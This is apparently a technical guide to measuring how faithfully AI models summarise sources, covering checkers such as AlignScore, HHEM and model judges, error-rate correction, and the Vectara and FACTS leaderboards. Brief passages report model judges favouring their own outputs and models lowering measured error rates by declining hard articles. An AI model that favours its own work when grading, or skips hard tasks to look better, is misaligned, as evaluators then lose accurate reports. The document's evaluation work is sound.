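The next step was to train models on examples closer to the task. AlignScore (2023) cuts the source into passages of roughly 350 tokens (words or pieces of words) and compares each summary sentence with each passage. It again keeps the best match for each sentence and averages the scores. A single passage would hold the whole insomnia abstract, so the combined sentence is no longer a problem. AlignScore was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including entailment, paraphrase and question answering.

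That breadth did not make AlignScore reliable with figures. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, describe a passage that gives the height of the Blue Ridge Mountains as about 2,000 ft. AlignScore gave a sentence with "2,000 ft" a score of 0.98, but the same sentence with "2000 ft" a score of 0.02. It also passed a misspelt name, "Mari Louze" for Marie Louise, with 0.97. These failures were hand-picked by the makers of a rival model, and the mountain example shows AlignScore rejecting a correct figure, not accepting a wrong one. Still, nobody should trust such a checker to tell 9 from 19 without testing it first. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi responded by adding training examples with altered names and numbers, in which changing "100" to "101" counted as an error but changing it to "one hundred" did not.

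*MiniCheck* (2024) trains a classifier on realistic errors constructed with GPT-4. To catch some of these errors, the classifier must check several facts in one claim and combine information from several sentences of the source. The paper reports that the classifier, which has 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at a four-hundredth of the cost.

The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) comes from Vectara, the company behind the FaithBench annotations. According to the software company Kolena in *Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) Score*, Vectara built an early version by taking a language model that had learned entailment and training it further on summaries. HHEM receives the source and the summary together and outputs one probability, from 0 for hallucinated to 1 for consistent. Vectara suggests a cut-off of 0.5. In one of Vectara's examples, the source is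 "Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny" and the summary is "Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg". ROUGE-1 would be 100% because all the words match, but HHEM gives 0.05. A later open version needs under 600 MB of memory and takes about 1.5 seconds to process 2,000 tokens on an ordinary processor, according to Vectara's model card, *hallucination evaluation model*.

The obvious cut-off of 0.5 puts no limit on how many errors get through. Vectara's *hallucination detection commercial vs open source a deep dive* reports a median score of at least 0.643 for the open model on one set of hallucinated summaries, so most of them passed. Vectara was promoting its commercial model, which had a median of at most 0.063 on the same summaries, but the open model is also its own product. Evaluators can choose the cut-off using a labelled sample of the kind of text they want to check, as Laban and colleagues did.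 A higher cut-off catches more errors but also rejects more sound summaries.

An editor also can't tell from a single score for a whole summary which part is wrong. If HHEM gives the insomnia summary 0.3, the editor still has to find the 19.

### Splitting the summary into claims

Claim splitting solves that problem. A language model rewrites the summary as a list of short statements, a checker looks for evidence for each one, and the score is

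supported claims / all claims

The insomnia summary again scores 5/7, or 71%, and "the difference was 19 minutes" is listed as one of the two failed claims. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, made this score well known. They used it on biographies and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The second step can use any of the checkers described so far. *FENICE*, for instance, matches claims to the source with an entailment model.

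Herserant and Guigue (2025), in *SEval-Ex*, found that a checker agrees better with human ratings when it splits only the summary into statements and leaves the source whole. Their first version split both texts and had a language model look for pairs of statements that expressed the same fact. Its correlation with human ratings of consistency was 0.23 (the paper's text gives 0.30). Splitting the text three sentences at a time raised the correlation to 0.31. Comparing the summary's statements with the source's original sentences raised it to 0.58, higher than a GPT-4 judge had reached on the same summaries. They attribute the improvement to keeping context that is lost whenever text is rewritten.

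Another reason may be that requiring the *same* fact is stricter than requiring support. "People who took the drug fell asleep sooner" follows from the abstract, but it isn't equivalent to any statement there because the abstract gives a figure. SEval-Ex also combines the supported share with the share of source statements that the summary covers, in an F1 score. If a short summary correctly reports 3 of 30 source statements and contains no errors, its F1 is only 2 × 1 × 0.1 / (1 + 0.1) = 0.18. This penalizes brevity, and omissions should be measured separately.

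Splitting can also introduce errors that aren't in the summary. The correct sentence, with 9 minutes, contains six claims, all supported. A careless splitter might turn "the trial had 240 adult participants" into "240 adults took the drug", which is false, since half of them took a placebo. It might also turn the difference between the groups into "people fell asleep 9 minutes sooner", which a strict checker would reject because it leaves out the comparison group. The correct sentence would then score 4/6, or 67%, lower than the summary with two real errors.

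Other splitting mistakes hide errors in the summary. A splitter that can see the source may silently correct 19 to 9, so it should receive only the summary. It may also drop an attribution such as "a study reported", which matters for Source B. The instructions should therefore ask for claims that make sense alone and keep every "than", "reported" and "only if". Reading 50 splits by hand takes about an hour and is well worth doing before trusting the scores.

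Padding a summary raises its supported share, even if the summary is split into claims perfectly. Adding three trivial true claims to the insomnia summary raises its score from 5/7 to 8/10, with both errors still there. Herserant and Guigue saw something similar when they planted errors in summaries. False events cut the average score from 0.97 to 0.33, but invented details cut it only to 0.75, because the rest of the summary was still sound. They describe this as appropriate tolerance for minor elaborations, but it could be inappropriate for medical summaries, because an invented side effect is also a detail. The number of unsupported claims per summary is useful alongside the share, because padding doesn't change it.

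Whether to split a summary into claims before checking it depends on the checker. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested checkers on whole summaries and on separate claims, using four datasets. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that a system fetches documents and writes its answer from them.) They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad summaries that the checker flags and the share of good summaries that it passes. Random guessing gets 50%. Checking claim by claim raised the larger AlignScore model from 58% to 65% and a small MiniCheck model from 63% to 69%. GPT-4o scored lower on claims (73%) than on whole summaries (77%), although the prompts differed. A small model probably benefits from checking one fact at a time, while a large one can handle several and loses context when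 the summary is split.

### Language models as judges

The simplest way to check a summary now is to give it to a general language model along with the source and ask whether the source supports it. Recent studies such as *Averaging Bias* rely heavily on language models as judges. Small classifiers remain useful where cost or speed matters, but they are becoming less distinct from large judges because developers now train small models to imitate them.

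*Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (2026) trains a small model to explain its assessment of a summary before rating it. The model learns from short explanations and scores for accuracy, coherence and coverage, all produced by a larger model with 120 billion parameters. The researchers trained the small model on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on news. Its accuracy ratings correlated more strongly with human ratings than those of trained models that rated directly or reasoned freely first.

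#### What to put in the prompt

A judge knows nothing about the evaluator's definition of faithfulness unless the prompt contains it. For the insomnia case, a reasonable prompt would be:

> Below are a source and one claim from a summary of it. Using only the source, decide whether it supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. First quote the words in the source that bear on the claim, then give your verdict. Figures must match, apart from rounding to the nearest whole number.

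The instruction "using only the source" rules out true additions from the model's memory. The three verdicts separate contradictions from additions, which most classifiers don't do. The quotation gives a person something to check, and a program can confirm that the words occur in the source. A current model should easily reject 19 when "by 9 minutes compared with placebo" is quoted directly above its verdict.

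"The drug helps people with insomnia" is the harder case. A judge could reasonably call it supported, since the drug did help some people with insomnia. An evaluator who wants to count overreach as an error has to add to the prompt that a claim about people in general needs evidence about people in general.

Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *Faithfulness metric fusion*, cite several studies in which language models used as judges tended to be too confident that a text was faithful. They also report that finer scales help, such as a rating from 1 to 5, or a yes-or-no verdict adjusted by the probability the model assigned to its answer, so that a less probable yes scores lower. They propose combining several checkers, from word overlap to model judges, with weights learned from human labels. The combination correlated better with human judgement in every domain they tested, but it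 needs those labels first.

#### Several judges

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. But their mistakes are usually related. If all three wrongly accept "helps people with insomnia", voting won't catch the error.

The results of Tamber and colleagues are consistent with this. A majority vote of o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, which performed about equally well, beat o3-mini alone on three of four datasets. On one set of news summaries, balanced accuracy rose from 85% to 88%. In another test, they combined o3-mini with three weaker judges, and the vote did worse than o3-mini alone (80% against 84%).

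Another reason to use several judges is that a model may favour its own writing. There was little sign of that here. Gemini flagged 31 of its own responses and 29 of o3-mini's, while o3-mini flagged 64 of its own and 52 of Gemini's. The judges did differ in severity, so an error rate from a model judge means little unless the judge is named. Of the 511 responses that Gemini wrote, Gemini flagged 6%, o3-mini 10% and Llama 14%.

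#### Showing the judge known errors

Human annotators improve when they see examples of what counts as an error, and Tamber and colleagues tried the same with a model. Their method, FaithJudge, uses FaithBench, which has ten labelled summaries of each article. To check one summary, they put the other nine into the prompt, along with the passages that annotators marked, the matching parts of the source, and the labels.

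Annotators had labelled each summary either consistent or unwanted. The judge (o3-mini set to high reasoning) flagged 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries (81%) and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones (87%), for a balanced accuracy of 84%. The best checker without the examples reached 69%. With more examples in the prompt, the judge found more errors but also raised slightly more false alarms.

The judge still had difficulty with benign and questionable cases. It flagged 34 of 84 summaries labeled "benign" and 38 of 67 labeled "questionable", which is close to chance. When the researchers counted all of these as errors, agreement was 77.6%, compared with 65.2% for the same judge without examples. Annotators disagree about such cases, so no checker could match the labels perfectly.

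In the insomnia case, FaithJudge would help most with the overreach. If annotators had already marked "the drug works for insomnia" as an error in another system's summary of Source A, the judge would have a precedent for "The drug helps people with insomnia". It would help less with an error that no earlier system had made. The method also needs people to label several summaries of every source. This is practical for a benchmark, where new systems keep summarising the same articles, but the method is no use for a new document whose summaries nobody has labelled.

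### Checking against the outside world

ROUGE measures a summary's similarity to a reference summary, so it cannot establish whether the summary is faithful to its source or true. The other methods compare a claim with a text, which does not have to be the one the system summarised. They can check factual correctness if they compare the claim with outside evidence instead. Laban and colleagues describe this as a separate task, in which the checker searches a collection for relevant evidence and decides whether that evidence supports the claim, refutes it or leaves it open.

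Claim splitting suits this best, because a short claim makes a good search query. A classifier such as HHEM can judge the evidence but can't find it, so it needs a search engine to supply it. A model judge can run searches if it has the tools, or it can rely on what it learned in training. Malin and colleagues warn that relying on training affects reliability, and doing so also brings back the problem of the birthdays.

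The two kinds of check can give different results. The explanation of a placebo fails when checked against the abstract but passes when checked against an encyclopaedia. A wider search doesn't help to check the claim about 19 minutes, because the claim concerns this trial and the trial's own report is the best evidence. A search might even mislead the checker by turning up another trial that found 19 minutes.

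Scoring a claim by its best match causes a more serious problem when there are several sources. Suppose the collection contains both Source A and Source B, and the claim is "The drug brings sleep forward by 30 minutes." Source B reports exactly that, so the claim passes with a nearly perfect score, which reflects neither the 9 minutes in Source A nor the impossible interval in Source B. Checking whether any sentence supports the claim works for a single source, but with many sources it lets a claim pass even if only the worst study supports it. A checker that also reported the strongest *contradiction* would at least expose the conflict. Resolving it means weighing the two studies. An evaluator can ask a model judge to do that, but then has to test whether the judge is able to.

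### Choosing a checker

For most new projects, it makes sense to run number matching and a small classifier on every summary, then have a model judge check the flagged summaries claim by claim. The judge should also check a random sample of the unflagged ones to show what the first two checks miss.

| Checker | When to use it | What it tends to miss | Cost | Can it check truth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
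| ROUGE | Comparing wording with a reference; never for faithfulness | Wrong digits, missing "not" | Almost none, once a reference exists | No |
| Number and name matching | First filter on every summary | Wrong use of a number that is in the source | Almost none | Only with outside text |
| Questions (QAGS) | When readable evidence about names and figures matters | Wrong verbs, near-miss answers | Dozens of model answers per summary | Yes, with outside text |
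| Sentence entailment (SummaC) | Short sources, simple sentences | Wrongly rejects sentences that combine facts | Grows with source length × summary length | Yes, with outside text |
| Trained classifier (AlignScore, MiniCheck, HHEM) | Large volumes, private data, live systems | Some changes to names and figures; subtle overreach | About a second on ordinary hardware | Yes, if a search supplies the evidence |
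| Claim splitting (FActScore, SEval-Ex) | Long summaries; finding the exact error | Context lost in splitting | One split plus one check per claim | Yes, the best suited |
| Model judge | Difficult text, special definitions of error | Overreach that the prompt doesn't mention | One or more calls to a large model | Yes, with search |
| Judge with labelled examples (FaithJudge) | Testing new systems on a fixed set of sources | Kinds of error that no earlier system made | Human labels for every source, plus a long prompt | Not as designed |

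## Testing the checker and reading published error rates

A checker makes mistakes, and they affect every error rate computed with it. Suppose a checker flags 10% of a system's summaries. The true share with an unsupported claim could be 15%, 7% or zero, depending on how often the checker misses errors and how often it raises false alarms. Interpreting the 10% requires measuring both rates on summaries that people have labelled.

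### Misses and false alarms

Here, a summary is faulty if it contains at least one unsupported claim. Sensitivity is the share of faulty summaries that the checker flags, and specificity is the share of sound summaries that it passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, has the same weakness as raw agreement between annotators, because a checker can score well by passing every summary if most of them are sound.

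This happened in the tests for FACTS Grounding, Google DeepMind's public ranking of how well models stick to a document when answering requests about it. To choose the judges for the ranking's current version, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tried several language models and two prompts on 320 human-labelled responses. About 79% of the responses were "grounded", the FACTS term for faithful. The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures.

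| Judge | Accuracy | Ungrounded responses flagged (of 68) | Grounded responses passed (of 252) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that passes everything | 79% | 0 | 252 (100%) | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 81% | 10 (15%) | 249 (99%) | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 76% | 33 (49%) | 210 (83%) | 66% |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 72% | 46 (68%) | 183 (73%) | 70% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy of any judge in the comparison but missed 58 of the 68 ungrounded responses. Cheng and colleagues sensibly chose Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 instead, although both were less accurate than a program that passes every response. Gemini 2.5 Flash still missed half of the ungrounded responses, and GPT-5 rejected more than a quarter of the grounded ones.

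The prompt can matter as much as the model. For the first version of the ranking in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried seven prompts on each of three judges. GPT-4o missed 98% of the ungrounded responses with one prompt and 18% with another, but with the second it also rejected 39% of the grounded ones. They chose a third prompt, with which it missed 32% of the ungrounded responses and rejected 17% of the grounded ones. An evaluator therefore has to test the exact combination of model and prompt, and test again when either changes.

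### Building the test set

With only 68 faulty responses, the 95% interval around Gemini 2.5 Flash's 49% extends about 12 points to each side. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 points takes about 250 faulty summaries. If one summary in ten is faulty, finding that many requires labelling about 2,500 summaries chosen at random.

Measuring a checker's sensitivity requires labelling some summaries it didn't flag, because those include the errors it missed. If annotators label only flagged summaries, the sensitivity will always come out at 100%. They can still save work by labelling a sample from each group and scaling up the results. Suppose a checker flags 1,000 of 10,000 summaries. Annotators label 200 of the flagged summaries and find half of them faulty, which gives an estimated 500 faulty summaries in that group. They label 400 of the other 9,000 and find 8 faulty, which gives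 an estimated 180. Sensitivity is then 500/680, or 74%, and specificity is 8,820/9,320, or 95%. The sensitivity estimate is imprecise because it depends on the 8 faulty summaries found in the unflagged sample.

The labels need checking too, especially if a model helped to produce them. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, asked two specialists to relabel 624 sentences from each of two benchmarks. In the older benchmark, annotators had seen one model's opinion of each sentence, and their labels had a balanced accuracy of 80% when measured against the specialists' labels. When these annotators were wrong, they had agreed with the model 95% of the time. In the newer one, MSumBench, annotators saw one model's argument that the sentence was faithful and another's that it wasn't, with a third model reviewing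 the arguments, and balanced accuracy was 93%. A checker built on the same model that advised the annotators could be marked correct for repeating that model's mistakes. Annotators who forgive small errors, as some seem to, would also distort the test, because a strict checker's correct objections would count as false alarms.

An overall figure can also hide poor performance in one domain or language. If a checker catches 90% of faulty news summaries and 50% of faulty medical ones, and three quarters of the faulty summaries in the test set are news, its sensitivity is 80%. A hospital that relied on this figure would miss far more errors than it expected. MSumBench covers six domains in English and Chinese, and the faithfulness scores from all four of its model judges matched human scores less closely in Chinese than in English. GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.52, and Llama 3.1 70B's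 from 0.55 to 0.41. The annotators' agreement with each other also varied, from an alpha of 0.67 on news to 0.46 on medical papers, so inconsistent labels may partly explain why a checker seems weak on medicine.

Document length needs a separate test. Jacovi and colleagues note that specialised classifiers either accept only short texts or cannot do the reasoning that some checks need. A checker that accepts long texts can still miss the relevant line among thousands of others. An evaluator can test for this by planting an error in a summary sentence and having the checker compare that sentence with sources of different lengths. In the insomnia case, the checker would compare the incorrect 19-minute sentence with the three-sentence abstract, then with a 10-page report of the trial, then with the report plus 100 pages of appendices. It would do the same with the correct sentence, which says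 9 minutes. The checker's sensitivity is falling if it passes more of the planted errors as the document grows, and its specificity is falling if it rejects more of the correct sentences.

Another stress test is to reword an accurate summary without changing its meaning, for instance by replacing "120 adults" with "half of the 240 adults". The checker's verdict should stay the same. This test is also worth running at each document length, because a reworded claim shares fewer words with the line that supports it and may be harder to match in a long document.

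### Correcting an error rate

Once sensitivity and specificity are known, a little algebra removes the checker's average mistakes from an error rate. The flagged summaries consist of the faulty ones that the checker caught and the sound ones that it rejected:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

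Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If a checker with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 100 of 1,000 summaries, the true error rate is 0.05/0.75, or about 6.7%. About 67 summaries are therefore faulty, and the checker catches 53 of them. It also flags 5% of the 933 sound summaries, or another 47, so nearly half of its flags are false.

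If the specificity is 0.90 instead, the formula gives zero, because a checker that rejects a tenth of all sound summaries would flag 10% of a perfect system's output. When errors are rare, specificity matters much more than sensitivity, because most summaries are sound and any of them could be wrongly flagged.

The correction assumes that the checker performs on the new summaries as it did on the test set. A corrected rate below 0% or above 100% usually means it doesn't, though chance can also produce one in a small sample. Without a test set of similar texts, the formula only shows how wide the range of possible rates is.

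Rankings of systems are more reliable than their measured error rates. If the checker's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every system, the correction widens the differences between the rates but doesn't change their order. The order can change if sensitivity or specificity differs between systems.

### Judges that grade their own work

One reason for unequal treatment is that a model may score its own writing higher. Jacovi and colleagues found that their three judges rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. Tamber and colleagues found little sign of this in Gemini and o3-mini. Min and colleagues compared each judge's score for its own summaries with the average score from other judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own summaries higher than the other judges did, while Llama 3.1 70B scored its own lower.

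A judge that is lenient with every model will also rate its own responses more highly than other judges do, so an evaluator has to subtract general leniency to measure self-preference. In the first FACTS results, on the public half of the test, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 90% of its own responses, about 10 points more than the average of the other two judges. But it also passed 71% of the responses from o1-mini, an OpenAI model, which was 14 points more than the others did, so it was lenient in general. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked itself first of nine models on the public half and fourth on the private half, which looks more like noise than self-preference.

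An evaluator who uses several models as judges can recompute the ranking, leaving out one judge at a time, to see whether a model's rank depends on its own vote.

### Longer summaries fail more often

Most public boards count a whole summary as faulty if it contains one unsupported claim. This makes length matter. If each sentence has a chance p of containing an error, and errors occur independently, the share of faulty summaries with n sentences is

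1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a per-sentence error rate of p = 2%, 9.6% of five-sentence summaries and 18.3% of ten-sentence summaries contain at least one error. The share of faulty summaries nearly doubles even though the per-sentence error rate is the same. In practice, errors tend to cluster because one misreading of a document may affect several sentences, so the real increase is probably somewhat smaller.

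The checker's false alarms add up in the same way. A checker that wrongly flags 1% of sound sentences will reject 14% of sound 15-sentence summaries. Longer summaries therefore look worse both because they tend to contain more real errors and because they trigger more false alarms, and the system is responsible only for the real errors. Reporting the error rate per sentence or per claim removes most of this effect, and leaderboards that don't publish that rate should at least publish the average summary length.

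### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara's leaderboard is probably the best known for summaries. Vectara sells hallucination detection, so high error rates are good for its business, and the leaderboard runs on the commercial version of the company's own checker, HHEM. Vectara's post announcing the current leaderboard ends by offering readers HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations. The old leaderboard also ranked one of Vectara's own systems, Mockingbird-2-Echo, fifth. None of this makes the figures wrong, but it is a reason to want outside checks, and the articles used for the current leaderboard are not public.

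Vectara's old *Hallucination Leaderboard* gave each model 1,000 short documents to summarise, mostly from CNN and the Daily Mail. By August 2025 the best models had hallucination rates below 1%. Vectara computed the rates on the 831 documents that every model had summarised, so o3-mini's 0.8% and GPT-4o's 1.5% correspond to about 7 and 12 summaries. A difference of five summaries is very weak evidence that o3-mini is more faithful.

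In November 2025 Vectara replaced the documents with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Vectara rates about half as high complexity, such as a technical manual on which pins determine how a chip starts up. In the new prompt, Vectara tells models to write a concise summary of no more than 20% of the passage's length, using only the information in it, and includes the instructions "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." On the board, Vectara counts any summary with an HHEM score under 0.5 as a hallucination.

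| Model | Old board, August 2025 | New board, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% to 4.9%, depending on reasoning effort | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |

Newer models have since replaced all four, but the table still shows how much a rate depends on the texts. Summary length could explain much of the change. On the old board, gpt-oss-120b's summaries averaged 82 words. By the formula above, its rate would rise from 2.4% to 10% if its summaries were about 4.3 times as long, or some 350 words, even if its error rate per word stayed the same. The new prompt allows summaries of that length for any article of 1,800 words or more. Flash-Lite's rate hardly changed, so either it kept its summaries short or it handled the harder articles better. The board lists average summary length next to each rate, and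 readers comparing two models should look at it first.

Vectara reports higher error rates for complex articles than for simple ones, and rates that generally rise with article length. It attributes both patterns to the summarisers. They could equally come from HHEM, which has to find support for each statement in the same long and difficult articles. The announcement does not report how often HHEM misses errors or raises false alarms on these articles.

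The board's rates put some limit on false alarms. Flash-Lite's 3.3% includes any false alarms, so HHEM cannot have wrongly rejected much more than 3.3% of its summaries. If that held for every model, false alarms would explain only a small part of Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% rate. There is no similar limit on misses. If HHEM catches half of the faulty summaries, Flash-Lite's true rate could be above 6%.

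The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that FaithJudge, another Vectara checker, which sees labelled examples, gave GPT-4o an error rate of 15.85% and a revised DeepSeek-R1 9.78%. On Vectara's old board, GPT-4o had 1.5% and the same version of R1 had 7.7%. The tasks and texts differ, so neither result refutes the other, but a buyer choosing between those two models would have reached opposite conclusions from the two rankings.

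Refusals also affect the rates. The new board computes a model's rate only on the articles it summarised, and the prompt supplies a sentence for declining. Suppose a model would write faulty summaries for 10% of the articles if it summarised them all, but it declines the hardest 5%, half of which it would have got wrong. Its rate falls to 7.5/95, or 7.9%. Vectara publishes the answer rate for this reason, and its chart of the best 25 models includes only those that answered at least 95% of the time. The old board was stricter and compared models only on 831 common documents, although this discarded a sixth of the data.

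### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding covers more than summaries. Its 1,719 human-written requests each concern a document of up to 32,000 tokens (2,500 on average). Roughly 30% are to find and summarise something, and another 32% are to find a fact. Half are private so that developers cannot train on them.

A model could get a high faithfulness score by saying almost nothing. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy in a report and is told that it is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too". The reply is fully grounded but names no specific challenge. FACTS therefore has an eligibility stage, in which judges decide whether the response addresses the request. An ineligible response counts as inaccurate, even if it is faithful. In the first version, a response was disqualified only if all three judges agreed.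 Disqualification lowered scores by 1 to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. Requiring agreement was prudent, because each judge matched human labels on only 67 to 70% of the 450 responses used to test this stage.

In the grounding stage, each judge model checks whether the document supports every claim in the response that needs support. A response fails if even one such claim is unsupported. The score is the share of responses that pass, averaged over the judges. The current judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, are also ranked on the leaderboard.

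Google DeepMind (2025) launched the wider FACTS suite in December 2025. The suite score averages grounding with three other tests, which cover questions about images, web searches and facts recalled from memory. At launch, Gemini 3 Pro led the suite with 68.8%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro led on grounding, with 74.2% to Gemini 3 Pro's 69.0%. Recalling facts from memory, which closed-book tests such as AA-Omniscience also measure, is a different ability from summarising a document faithfully. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62% on grounding and 31% on memory. Anyone choosing a summariser should therefore ignore the suite score and look at grounding alone. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led on grounding with 76.17%, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*.

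GPT-5.2, the best model then available, scored about 76%, but it probably produced ungrounded answers less than a quarter of the time. In tests, the two judges flagged an average of 58% of ungrounded responses and 22% of grounded ones. A model that never made an ungrounded claim would therefore score about 78%, only two points higher than GPT-5.2.

| Model | Grounding score | Observed failure rate | Corrected failure rate |
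|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76.2% | 23.8% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 25.8% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 31.0% | 25% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 37.9% | 44% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 78% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 63.8% | 116% |

The last row is impossible, so at least one assumption behind the correction is false. The formula ignores the eligibility stage, but in the first version this affected only a few percent of responses. The small test set also contributes. With only 252 grounded responses, the judges' average false-alarm rate could be 18% instead of 22%, which would make GPT-5.2's corrected rate about 15% instead of 5%. The most likely additional cause is that the judges are more accurate on some models' responses than on others. For example, o3's writing style may make them object more often, whether or not its claims are grounded.

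The corrected figures are therefore no better as measurements than the originals, but they do show that the leaderboard can't be used to determine how often a leading model strays from its document. The published margins of about 2 points don't help, because they account only for chance in which requests were tested, not for the judges' mistakes. Large gaps in the ranking, such as the 38 points between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, probably reflect real differences between the responses, but these could be differences in style as well as faithfulness.

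### Do reasoning models summarise less faithfully?

Vectara's announcement singles out reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had error rates above 10%, while the small, fast Flash-Lite had the lowest. It would be odd if working through a document in steps made a model worse at reporting what it says.

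Comparing different models can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because they differ in many other ways. The old board allows some closer comparisons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an error rate of 4.4% without extended thinking and 4.5% with it. GPT-5's rate fell from 4.9% at minimal effort to 1.4% at high effort, and o4-mini's fell from 6.8% at low effort to 5.1% at high. Only the DeepSeek comparison supports the suspicion that reasoning increases errors. R1 had a rate of 14.3%, against 3.9% for V3, the model DeepSeek built it from, but a later version of R1 had 7.7%. So reasoning did not consistently increase errors on short news articles.

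FACTS doesn't show a general penalty either. In its first results, the two reasoning models from OpenAI came last. A year later GPT-5, which reasons, scored 70% on grounding against 46% for GPT-4.1, which doesn't. (GPT-5 was one of the judges, but a gap of 24 points is far larger than any self-preference reported so far.)

That leaves the results for the longer and harder articles on Vectara's new board, which have three plausible explanations. The models may make real errors, for example by drawing a conclusion during their reasoning and then reporting it as if it were in the passage. They may write longer summaries, which have more room for errors. Or they may state things that follow from the passage but do not appear in it. Vectara's prompt forbids such inferences, but they are still faithful to the passage. For example, a summary might state that 120 people took the insomnia drug when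 the abstract gives only "half" of 240. If HHEM rejects that statement, the board counts it as a hallucination, though most readers would consider it simple arithmetic.

An evaluator could tell these explanations apart by having one model write summaries of the same length from the same articles, with reasoning switched on and off. Annotators who don't know which setting produced a summary would then label the flagged statements, and a sample of the others, as contradicted, added or entailed. More contradictions and additions with reasoning on would mean that the models do get worse. If the extra flags fell mainly on entailed statements, the checker or a prompt that bans sound inferences would be at fault. Only Vectara can run this test on its private articles, but a buyer would learn more from running it on a hundred documents of the kind they need summarised.

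## Measuring omissions and overstated conclusions

A checker that compares each sentence of a summary with the source cannot detect what the summary leaves out. Suppose a system summarises Source A as "A 12-week trial compared a drug with a placebo in 240 adults with mild insomnia." The source supports every claim, but the reader never learns whether the drug worked. Another system writes "The drug shortened the time to fall asleep compared with placebo", which is also faithful but omits the size of the effect, so a reader could assume it was an hour. The sentence "The drug helps people with insomnia" extends a finding about adults with mild insomnia to everyone with insomnia. A strict annotator would call this sentence unsupported, but a model judge may well pass it unless its prompt mentions overreach.

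### Scoring what a summary leaves out

The evaluator starts by reading the source and listing its key points, before seeing any summary. The order matters because a fluent summary makes the points it includes look like the important ones. Ideally two people write lists independently and then agree on one. They give each point a weight according to how much a reader would lose without it, and then compute

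coverage = (weight of the points that the summary gives correctly) / (weight of all the points)

The table applies this to three summaries of Source A. The first is the one above that omits the result. The second is the original insomnia summary, which gives 19 minutes and ends with a general claim. The third is "Adults with mild insomnia fell asleep 9 minutes sooner on the drug than on placebo (95% interval 2 to 16)."

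| Key point | Weight | No result | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug shortened the time to fall asleep | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| The difference was 9 minutes | 3 | no | wrong | yes |
| The interval was 2 to 16 | 2 | no | no | yes |
| The comparison was with placebo | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| The patients were adults with mild insomnia | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| The trial lasted 12 weeks | 1 | yes | yes | no |
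| It had 240 participants | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| **Coverage** | 14 | 43% | 64% | 86% |
| **Unsupported claims** | | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If only unsupported claims are counted, the summary with no result scores the same as the corrected one. A shorter summary, "Researchers tested a drug against a placebo", would also score the same, with 14% coverage. Coverage has the opposite weakness, since a system can score 100% by copying the whole abstract. Evaluations should therefore report both figures together and give every system the same word limit.

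The weights are a matter of judgement, and they change the result. If all seven points counted equally, the original summary and the corrected one would both score 5/7. Marking one or two points as essential is safer, because a summary without them then fails whatever its total. In Source A, the essential points would be the direction and size of the effect.

Some kinds of document already have a list of what they should report. *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline* (Abiola, Nepogodiev and colleagues, 2026) turned CONSORT, a reporting guideline for randomised trials, into 14 items worth 25 points in total and applied them to the abstracts of 651 surgical trials. The abstracts averaged 9.06 points, or 36%. A system that reads only the abstract can't recover the missing items, even if it covers the abstract perfectly.

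Adding coverage and faithfulness into one score hides differences in either. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes a test at a Dutch hospital, where eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which were machine-written. The machine's summaries were less complete than the physicians' (a median of 4.5 against 5 out of 5), about as correct, and more concise. The median total was 14 out of 15 for each group, but both of a summary's reviewers trusted it for 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the machine's.

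### Twenty summaries of a car crash

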